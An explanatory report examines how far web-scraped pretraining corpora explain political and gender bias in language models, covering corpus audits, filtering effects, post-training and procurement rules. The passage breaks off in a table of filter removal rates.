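# Does web-scraped pretraining data explain ideological and gender bias in language model outputs?

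## Training data, bias and what it would mean to explain one by the other

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from very large collections of writing, most of which developers copy from the web. Their answers to contested political questions often favour one side, and they may describe women, men and LGBTQ people differently when nothing in the request calls for it. Many researchers argue that models pick up these biases from the web, which is full of prejudice and partisanship. This explanation is plausible, but it is harder to say how much of the bias it accounts for, because many other steps between collecting the web text and producing an answer can also affect what a model writes.

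### From web page to assistant

Web-scraped training data is collected by crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. Few developers start from scratch, because the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes an archive of web pages from which most large training collections derive. The archive covers only part of the web, though people sometimes treat it as a complete copy. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes its limits: most of the pages are in English, regional coverage varies, and Facebook and the New York Times block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl also doesn't clean the archive for model builders. It deliberately leaves in hate speech so that researchers can study it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*.

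Developers therefore filter the scraped text, using rules or automatic classifiers to decide which documents to keep. They usually combine what remains with books, Wikipedia and other chosen sources to form the corpus, the collection of text on which the model trains. The filtered web text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came to about 570 gigabytes.

In pretraining, the first and longest training stage, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this across the corpus. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true, fair or out of date. Hafner's *Do language models have an issue with gender?* illustrates the mixture of text with "women are the future"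 from a feminist blog, a company's diversity statement, men's-rights threads on Reddit and the comments under Andrew Tate's videos. From this mixture, the model learns probabilities for different ways to finish a sentence that begins "women are", including sexist ones.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent voice. It will continue the opening of a feminist essay quite differently from the opening of a men's-rights post.

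Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which means training it further on example answers and on ratings of which answers people prefer. They commission, generate or select most of this data for the purpose. "The data caused it" can therefore refer to either pretraining or post-training data. The data hypothesis is a claim about the web text used in pretraining.

### Biased by which standard

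Ideological bias is a consistent tilt in a model's outputs towards one side of contested political questions. Gender bias is a systematic difference in outputs that depends on a person's gender. For example, Hafner and her co-authors examined 16 models and found that, across 110 illness-related terms, all of them associated transgender and gender-diverse people with mental rather than physical conditions. Bias about sexuality is a separate category, since a model could treat women and men alike and still write differently about gay and straight people.

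These definitions leave open what an unbiased output would look like. Researchers and regulators use at least four standards, and the standards conflict.

One standard for judging bias is equal treatment. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes a strict version called counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would stay the same were the person's gender or race different and all other relevant factors unchanged. A model that recommends engineering to Mark and teaching to Mary when their school records are identical fails this test. Another standard is whether the model's outputs match real-world frequencies. A model that writes "she" for most nurses violates equal treatment but may still match employment statistics closely.

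For political questions, a model's answers are often compared with public opinion. If seven in ten people in a country support a policy, a model that gives both sides equal weight is even-handed but unrepresentative. A model that endorses the policy seven times in ten is representative, but the minority will call it partisan. Accuracy is another standard, and a model can fail it while representing groups more evenly. In Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump objected to such a case, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images.

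How much bias there is to explain depends on the standard used to define it. Suppose a corpus mentions male and female nurses in exactly their real proportions, and a model reproduces those proportions. The model has a gender bias if the standard is equal treatment, and the corpus explains all of it, but there is no bias to explain if the standard is real-world frequency. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about the role of training data solely because they use different standards.

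### Where the data hypothesis came from

The best-known early evidence, which predates chat assistants, comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector). They used existing vectors that the GloVe method had produced from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. Each vector had 300 numbers, derived from counts of the other words within a ten-word window. Words with similar neighbours get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity.

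Their test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. Take a word *w*, a set *A* of career words and a set *B* of family words. The association score is

*s(w)* = (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A*) − (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *B*)

The researchers computed the score for eight male and eight female first names, took the difference between the two group averages, and divided it by the standard deviation across all sixteen. The result was 1.81, with male names closer to career words; by convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. Mathematics words were also closer to male terms than arts words were (1.06), as were science words (1.24). The team reproduced every finding it tried to reproduce from the psychological test, including the harmless preference for flowers over insects.

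They also checked whether the associations matched reality. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in that job who were women in the United States in 2015. So much of what looks like stereotype in the vectors also reflects the labour market fairly accurately, and the paper distinguishes such "veridical" associations from prejudice.

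This is unusually clean evidence about the origins of bias, because GloVe vectors come from counts of words in text, with no human raters and no post-training. But the algorithm also affects the result. Caliskan and colleagues note that GloVe compresses the counts in a way that substantially amplifies the signal in them, and that raw counts gave much weaker results in earlier pilot studies. Word vectors also do not answer questions about abortion or write job references, so applying the result to a modern assistant is an inference, though perhaps a reasonable one.

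At about the same time, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, generated analogies for the pair "she" and "he" from embeddings of news text and had ten crowd-workers judge each one. Stereotypes appeared there as well, so text from the worst parts of the web is not needed to produce them. Narayanan drew the boldest conclusion, writing in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP post about the draft paper, that AI trained on language "will inevitably imbibe these biases as well".

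*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a very large corpus can represent a narrow range of people, because each stage of building it leaves some out. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to have internet access. GPT-2's corpus consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Only 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls. Harassment drives some groups off the big platforms and onto blogs that have fewer incoming links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters then remove more text, including pages by and for LGBTQ people that contain a word on a blocklist. The paper concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the general population.

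Each step is persuasive, but the conclusion goes further than the figures support. Demographic data on Reddit users describe who chose the links in GPT-2's corpus, not who wrote the linked pages, let alone what those pages argue. The argument also yields no clear prediction about ideological bias, because a surplus of young contributors might push a corpus to the left on some questions while the loss of harassed minorities pushes it to the right. Finding out which way the corpus leans requires a count of the documents themselves.

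### Three places the bias could come from

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) argued on practical and causal grounds against the common view that a biased model simply reflects a biased dataset. She called this view "surprisingly sticky".

In practice, nobody can fully correct the data. To rebalance a dataset, developers would have to know in advance which sensitive features cause problems and have reliable labels for those features and all their proxies. They rarely have either for large collections of text or images. When the data remain imperfect, the model's design affects how much harm follows.

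The causal part of the argument rests on experiments in which design choices alone changed which groups bore the errors. Compressing a model reduces accuracy mainly on groups that are rare in the data. Techniques that protect privacy during training have a similar effect. In one study, they reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. The length of training also matters, because models learn rare and difficult features late, and stopping early ends training before the model has fully learned them.

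Most of this evidence concerns classifiers' error rates. A higher error rate on a rare group is not the same as a slant in written answers, and none of Hooker's examples shows compression making a model more left-wing or more sexist. But the same reasoning applies to language models: if two models can learn from the same data and differ in bias, the data cannot be the whole cause of the difference. Hafner's results include a possible example of a model's effect on bias in text. Llama and Mistral models often rated "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a less likely ending to a sentence about a person with testosterone than random words such as "windshield". This could be because the gender terms are rare in the corpus or because of how models handle rare words, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

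One candidate source of bias, and the one Caliskan and Bender had in mind, is the composition of the training text, which contains more of some views and associations than of others. Another is training and model design, which may distort the patterns in the text. The distortion of most interest is amplification, where outputs are more skewed than the training text. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites an early demonstration from image labelling, in which models showed more gender bias than the datasets they were trained on.

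Post-training is the remaining candidate, and researchers describe its effect in opposite ways. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked the base and chat versions of seven model families which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. After post-training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. This suggests that post-training creates bias, although Bladon and Bent concede that it may instead bring out a preference that their multiple-choice questions could not detect in the base model. Hafner argues nearly the reverse for gender, that post-training suppresses the expression of associations that remain in the model. Both may be right, since attitudes to countries and stereotypes about women need not have the same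 origin.

### What "explain" has to mean

Finding prejudice in the corpus and prejudice in the answers does not establish that one produced the other. The useful sense of "explain" is counterfactual. Hold everything else fixed, change the text, train again, and see how much the output changes. If *B* is the bias that some test measures, then

effect of the text = *B*(web text, method, post-training) − *B*(altered text, method, post-training)

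Under this definition, the result depends heavily on how the text is altered. A researcher might balance the corpus, delete one kind of document from it, or replace it with text of the opposite slant, and each change will give a different number. The claim that the web explains the bias is therefore always relative to some other corpus.

It also follows that the shares of the three sources need not add up to 100%. Suppose engineers in a corpus are men 70 times in 100, and a model trained on it writes "he" for an engineer 85 times in 100, which is 35 points above an even split. Balancing the text might lower the output to 50, removing all 35 points. Training on the original text with a method that copies its proportions without exaggerating them would lower the output to 70, removing 15 points. The text then accounts for all of the bias and the training method for nearly half of it. These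 shares overlap because the method can only exaggerate a skew that is already in the text.

The claim that training data explains bias can vary greatly in strength. To show that it explains some of the bias, a researcher only needs to change the text and detect a change in the output. To show that it explains most of the bias, the researcher must change the text in a way that removes more than half of the measured bias, by a stated standard and against a stated alternative. A third claim concerns direction, for example that a model leans left, or associates women with the home, because its training text does. If an experimenter adds conservative articles and a model's answers move right, this shows that text can move a model. It does not show that the ordinary mix of web pages gave the ordinary model its lean, because post-training may have favored one of several leanings that the text made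 available.

Hardly anyone can run the full experiment on a large model. Bender and colleagues doubted in 2021 that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language, and developers seldom publish their corpora. Researchers instead work with small models or continue a finished model's next-word training on added text.

The answer matters for US procurement rules, among other things. The 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and says developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs. An ideological tilt that comes from unedited web text is hard to call intentional, while one that comes from post-training at least results from someone's choices. The implementing memo lets agencies ask vendors about both pretraining and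 post-training (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The rules are still changing. In October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from its own contract clause but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

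Experiments that change the training text and retrain the model come closest to the counterfactual. Other evidence supplies part of it or substitutes for it when retraining is too expensive.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Audits of corpora and filters | Whose writing does the model train on, from what period, and what did developers throw away? |
| Tests of outputs | How large is the bias, and by which standard? |
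| Correlations between text and outputs, such as counts of left- and right-leaning documents set beside a model's answers | Do the two skews point the same way, and is the one in the outputs larger? |
| Experiments that change the text and retrain | Does different text produce different answers, and how different? |
| Models trained on text from one period | Do a model's attitudes follow the date of its corpus? |
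| Comparisons of base and post-trained models | How much of the measured bias appears only after pretraining? |
| Tracing methods, such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a document | Which documents pushed a particular output one way or the other? |

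## What web corpora contain by date, viewpoint and community

Researchers audit a corpus by tallying its documents, or a random sample of them, by source, date, viewpoint and the people they mention. They can do this only for corpora that developers have published, a few of which have become standard objects of study. C4, which Google researchers built from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, contains 365 million English documents. The Pile combines 22 smaller collections, including Wikipedia, and takes a relatively modest amount of its text from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb and FineWeb consist entirely of Common Crawl pages. Dolma 3, which is largely web-scraped, was used to train OLMo 3, a model whose developers release their training data.

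The raw archive behind most web corpora mixes many different kinds of pages. It holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The most frequent sites in December 2025 included the blog hosts Blogspot and WordPress, Wikipedia, eBay, the European Union's website and Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias. The archive lacks pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media.

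*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranked the websites in C4 by how much text each contributed, and Google's patent search site came first. Wikipedia, large newspapers and scientific publishers were also in the top 25. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so that text may be machine-translated. Very little of this material takes a position on abortion or immigration. Any political lean a model gets from C4 must therefore come from a small part of the corpus or from faint patterns across a large part of it.

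### When people wrote the text

Web pages often lack a usable date. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022), a study of social bias in US news, collected 520,798 articles from Common Crawl but could not extract a publication date from about 20% of them, even though news sites probably print dates more often than most sites.

Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of pages in C4 by looking up when the Internet Archive (a library of saved web pages) first indexed each of a million randomly chosen addresses. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a small but real remainder was 10 to 20 years old when Common Crawl collected it. The Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes indexes a page many months after the page is created. The method also dates the address rather than the text, so a Victorian novel posted in 2015 counts as text from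 2015.

These figures describe a corpus from 2019 and are now dated. They weaken one popular explanation of gender bias, that models repeat the attitudes of earlier generations because their training data contains so much old text. Where C4 contains old-fashioned views of women, people mostly published or republished them in the 2010s.

Later corpora draw on many more crawls. RefinedWeb, for instance, uses crawls from 2008 to February 2023. Crawl dates are not a reliable guide to the dates of the text, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data*. They saved one version of each of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then searched several training corpora for near-copies. They counted a document as a match if changing less than 20% of its characters would turn it into one of the saved versions, and assigned it to the month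 it resembled most.

One of the corpora was RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model. Although its makers had added a March 2023 download of Wikipedia, over 80% of the Wikipedia copies in it predated 2023.

The old copies get in because a crawler saves whatever is online that day, and much of that is old. Other websites copy a Wikipedia article and never update it, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions that go back to 2016. Developers try to delete repeated text (deduplication), but their programs miss copies that differ slightly, in one case only by white space. RefinedWeb's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but Wikipedia text still got in through other sites.

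Cheng and colleagues tested how well each model predicted each month's version of Wikipedia articles. The RedPajama model did best on versions from mid-2019, almost four years before its newest data. Models trained on The Pile did best on versions from March 2020, the date of its Wikipedia download, because The Pile includes that download three times. Without the extra copies, the best match moved to an earlier date. How often a developer repeats a source can therefore change the period that a model's knowledge reflects.

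The 80% figure applies to heavily edited encyclopedia articles, and most web pages are never revised. But on subjects where opinion or vocabulary has changed quickly, such as transgender rights, a model's training data may well contain more text from several years before its official cutoff than from the months just before it.

### Which side the political pages take

Political argument makes up little of any corpus. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a left or right lean in about 5% of the documents they sampled from four pretraining corpora. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55.

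*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by You, Lee, Lee and Kwon, examines only C4, but in more detail, covering 15 politically sensitive topics. Its code repository, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026), lists the keywords and search queries the team used to retrieve documents on each topic from the corpus. ChatGPT and Claude then rated each document's political orientation, from left to right, and its stance for or against the topic. They did so while playing people of different political views, such as a left-wing opponent of tax increases or a right-wing supporter of them.

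The researchers used equivalence testing to decide whether an average score was far enough from neutral to count as bias. This method checks whether the average lies inside a narrow band around neutral, whereas an ordinary significance test on a large sample will flag even a trivial difference. They also corrected for the number of tests they ran.

C4 was left-leaning and supportive overall. The lean was strong on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, an AI vendor's summary of the paper, reports that 73% of topics leaned left and 80% leaned supportive, which is 11 and 12 of the 15 topics. Pages on the free market leaned right, while pages on the death penalty leaned left and tended to oppose it.

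These numbers are best treated as rough. The raters are chatbots of the same general kind as those whose lean the data are supposed to explain, and a chatbot with its own lean may misjudge where the middle is. Having the raters play different people is meant to offset this, but the role changes the rating a great deal. In an example from the vendor's summary, a single editorial on tax reform received stance scores between −0.8 and 0.5. Keyword searches can also tilt a sample. A page against abortion is more likely to mention "the unborn" than "abortion rights", so a keyword list that relied on "abortion rights" would find mostly supporters.

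The study also measures distance from neutral, not from public opinion, so a corpus that matched public opinion perfectly would probably still be "supportive" of gender equality by a wide margin.

Another way to estimate the lean is to look at which outlets the news text comes from. Ceron and colleagues matched page addresses to 94 much-visited US news outlets, which they labelled left or right according to human ratings of each outlet's articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and 1.09% of Dolma 3, while right-leaning outlets supplied 0.22% and 0.20%. Around 85% of the matched documents therefore came from left-leaning outlets. Because 74 of the 94 outlets were labelled left, a crawler that took the same number of pages from each would have drawn 79% of its documents from left-leaning outlets. Most of the imbalance therefore reflects how many big American news sites lean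 left by this measure, and little of it is due to the crawler or the filters.

### Which news sites turn crawlers away

The supply of news text is changing because publishers can ask crawlers to stay out, using a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit a site and which pages they may read. Compliance is voluntary. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 websites and found increasing restrictions aimed at AI, along with mismatches between sites' stated policies and the rules they enforce.

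Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so blocking can change the mix of a web corpus as well as its size. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot.

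The crawler most relevant to pretraining corpora is CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites that blocked it rose from 4.79% to 48.31%, while the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 0.97% to 3.14%.

Blocking crawlers could raise misinformation's share of crawled news text even if nobody publishes more of it. As a rough example, suppose a crawl used to collect 80 pages from reputable sites for every 20 from misinformation sites. If CCBot obeys the rules, and the sites that block it are as large as those that don't, the same crawl would now collect about 41 and 19, and misinformation's share would rise from a fifth to nearly a third.

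The real change is probably smaller. Some sites refuse a crawler's requests instead of relying on robots.txt, and on that measure the gap can disappear. For example, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse Anthropic's ClaudeBot. New rules also don't remove text from the crawls that developers already have, though Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl has removed New York Times articles from some recent releases. Developers can also pay publishers for a licence. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training corpus, so the effect on corpora is still an inference.

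The effect of blocking on the political mix is less clear. The reputable group included outlets rated slightly left and slightly right of centre, and the study did not compare left-wing with right-wing sites. If the newspapers that leave are mostly ones that Ceron and colleagues labelled left-leaning, later corpora could shift to the right. They could also lose political news of every kind, leaving a larger share of text from shops and hobby blogs. Publishers that want to spread a message, including the Chinese state media whose text appears in Chinese-language corpora, have less reason to block crawlers.

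### Authors, subjects and descriptions

Underrepresentation of women in a corpus can mean that women wrote little of it, that it mentions women less often than it mentions men, or that it describes them negatively. One can occur without the others. For example, a forum written entirely by men might mention women constantly but with contempt.

Authorship is the hardest of these to measure, since web pages seldom give the writer's sex or background. Dodge and colleagues instead looked up where 175,000 of C4's pages were hosted and found 51.3% in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. The true gap is likely to be smaller because many foreign websites rent space in American data centres, but this is unlikely to account for all of it.

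OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 3. Even a well-written page was therefore left out unless one of Reddit's mostly young, mostly male users posted it and a few others upvoted it, which excluded pages on subjects those users ignored.

Wikipedia's editors are an even more male group, and their text has more influence in training than its length suggests, because developers deliberately repeat it, as in The Pile, and other websites copy it.

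Dialect also gives some evidence of who wrote the text in a corpus. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over 12 open corpora to find African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It identified the variety in 0.07% of documents in C4, 0.12% in RefinedWeb, 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. These shares are far smaller than the Black share of the United States population, but they undercount Black authors, many of whom write in standard English online. Some of the text the classifier identified was hip-hop lyrics or posts from corporate social media accounts.

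Researchers usually count pronouns to find out who the text is about, but some count documents and others count each occurrence of a word. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias tests, counts a document once if it contains any of "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". *MISGENDERED* (2023), which tests how well models handle pronouns, labels one table as a count of documents. But the table's figure for "he" in C4 is higher than the number of documents in C4, so the figures must be counts of the word itself.

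Developers of commercial models rarely publish this kind of information about their training data. Meta did so once, in *Llama 2* (2023), its technical report on the model of that name.

| Corpus | What the researchers counted | He | She | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Occurrences of the word | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 1.6 |
| The Pile | Occurrences of the word | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 2.4 |
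| OpenWebText | Occurrences of the word | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 2.9 |
| Llama 2's pretraining data | Documents with any form of the pronoun | 50.73% | 28.45% | 1.8 |

Male terms outnumber female terms in every corpus, though the margin varies. The ratio of male to female terms is highest in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText. This could be because the Reddit voters who picked the pages were mostly male, or because Reddit's users link to a lot of news about politicians and athletes, but the counts can't separate these explanations. Meta's researchers suggest that a model trained on such data may learn less about contexts in which "she" appears, and may then produce "he" more often.

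Counts of identity terms are harder to interpret than counts of pronouns. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that, in samples of about 10 billion tokens each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, "man" appears much more often than "woman" or "non-binary", and "christian" more often than "muslim", "jewish" or any other religious term tested. But "man" can also mean people in general, and because the researchers lowercased the text, the count for "christian" presumably includes people named Christian. Meta dropped "straight", "white" and "black" from its lists of the most common terms because they have other meanings. Singular "they", which many nonbinary people use, is hard to count because "they" can also be plural. *MISGENDERED* found "they" in large numbers, but the top examples it retrieved were plural.

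The skew towards men may be particular to pretraining text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that female nouns and pronouns outnumber male ones in the example answers that OLMo 3's developers used for post-training. If OLMo 3 still writes "he" too often, the pronoun counts in those examples don't explain it.

None of these counts shows how the text describes people, so researchers study that by looking at the words around mentions of people. For occupations, *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) describes counting the sentences that pair a mostly male job with "he" and those that pair it with "she". A corpus with equal numbers of "he" and "she" could still show a strong gender bias on this test if every "she" were a nurse and every "he" a surgeon.

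Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that contain "Jewish" or "Arab". Of those words, 73.2% were positive in the "Jewish" paragraphs and 65.7% in the "Arab" paragraphs. This gap of 7.5 percentage points narrowed to 4.5 in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. If either outlet blocked crawlers, the tone in which a later corpus mentions Arabs could therefore change, even if the number of mentions did not.

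Human readers pick up things that word counts miss. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of African American Language to judge texts from C4, and report that more than a quarter of the texts in that variety may be unsuitable for a model to produce and may reinforce stereotypes. The annotators agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text, but they agreed no more than chance would predict on whether it was stereotypical (a kappa of −0.021, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the finding about stereotypes is weak.

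The C4 study found strongly progressive text on gender equality and LGBTQ rights. Ceron and colleagues found that in Dolma 3, LGBTQ and racial minority issues were among the main topics of left-leaning documents but not of right-leaning ones. Yet pronoun counts show that these corpora mention men far more than women. Both can be true because people state opinions about equality in a small number of political documents, whereas "he" and "she" also occur in text that isn't about gender, such as recipes, match reports and patents. The same corpus could push a model to the left on questions about women's rights and still teach it that an engineer is probably a man.

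### Closed corpora, small samples and classifier errors

Apart from Meta's table, all of these figures come from corpora that anyone can download, not from those used to train the leading commercial models. C4 was used to train some of Google's older models, including T5 and PaLM, but its similarity to a current assistant's training data is a guess. That guess is reasonable for scraped text, since developers can scrape the same web, but poor for licensed and private text.

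Open corpora can also lack metadata. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) shows that The Pile records neither a document's web address nor the date it was scraped. Ceron and colleagues therefore had to leave The Pile out of their count of news outlets. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides domain statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and address lists from C4 and RefinedWeb, which makes it easier to separate what the web supplied from what a developer then removed.

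Few teams can process a whole corpus. Deas and colleagues used 38 million of FineWeb's 48.6 billion documents, less than a thousandth. A random sample of that size, or even of the 200,000 documents that Ceron and colleagues aimed for with most corpora, is large enough to estimate how common a broad category such as "left-leaning" is, but it is much less useful for studying small communities. If a group wrote 0.03% of the documents in a corpus, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 60 of them, too few to show much about how they vary.

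Classifier errors are a bigger worry than sample size, because a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Deas and colleagues had annotators check documents that their dialect classifier had picked out of C4. The annotators found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the documents classified with the lowest confidence, but in only 23.0% of those classified with the highest. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The real share of African American Language in C4 may therefore be well below the reported 0.07%, unless the classifier also missed a lot of it.

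The political classifier that Ceron and colleagues used is better, but its errors are uneven. On a test set of news articles, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It usually mislabelled the rest as neutral, which would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is. It also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. That error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only about 6% of Dolma 3 received a political label. But even if the classifier mislabelled only 2% of Dolma 3's neutral pages, those errors would make up nearly a third of the pages it labelled political.

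## What data filters remove, and how models trained on filtered text behave

Most of the text a crawler saves never reaches a model. According to Dodge and colleagues, the English pages in the snapshot behind C4 held about 1.4 trillion tokens, while C4 itself holds 156 billion. Much of the difference is junk, such as menus, placeholder text and pages with fewer than five sentences. But some filters select text by its content, and remove text associated with certain people and subjects more often than other text. If that skews a model's outputs, both the web and the developer's selection from it contribute to the bias.

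### How the filters work

The simplest content filter is a blocklist of words. C4's developers deleted every page containing any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting such words to users. It includes slurs, but also "sex". Long pages were the most likely to be deleted, because a single match was enough. The filter removed about 8% of the pages that had passed C4's other filters, but 21% of the text, and the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept.

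A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for abusiveness. Perspective API, a widely used one from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on forum comments that people had marked for obscenity, insults, threats or attacks on an identity. It gives each document a score from 0 to 1, and the developer deletes every document above a chosen threshold. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the C4 dataset and found that a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of the data, while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%.

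To build a quality classifier, developers choose a reference set of supposedly good text, such as Wikipedia, and train a simple model to distinguish it from a random sample of crawled pages by the words each contains. The classifier scores every crawled page by how closely it resembles the reference set. Some developers drop all pages below a cutoff, while others keep each page with a probability that rises with its score. The reference set for GPT-3 was Wikipedia, WebText and books, and for the first LLaMA it was the pages that Wikipedia articles cite.

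A quality classifier scores text by its resemblance to a reference set, and it may pick up resemblances that nobody intended. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2025 study of quality filtering, one classifier learned to score short texts highly because its reference set contained shorter texts than the web sample. The study also found that the pages that passed didn't look much like the reference set. The method helped because it threw out the worst pages.

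Developers of leading models say little about which filters they use. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent ones rarely give enough detail to reproduce the filtering. The evidence below therefore comes from filters whose methods have been published, most of them several years old.

### Who disappears from the corpus

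Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages that the C4 blocklist had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Among terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, those for sexual orientation (including "heterosexual") were the most likely to appear on a removed page. In a sample of 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

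The blocklist deleted legitimate writing about gay people, but by the same figures, 78% of the "lesbian" pages were offensive or sexual, and many of those were presumably pornography. Without the blocklist, a model would be trained on more pages about lesbians, and a larger share of them would probably be pornographic. Dodge and colleagues didn't train models with and without the blocklist, so it isn't clear which would write about lesbians with less prejudice.

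Word lists also miss a lot, since a page can argue that trans people are dangerous without using any listed word. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* describes a Washington Post investigation that found anti-trans, white supremacist and QAnon sites in C4. The investigation also found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", which is on the blocklist.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same text and counted the mentions of people each one removed. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of named people with entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and birthplace. They grouped these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. One filter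 used the Shutterstock list, the source of the C4 blocklist, but removed only the sentence containing a match.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
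| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, WebText as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

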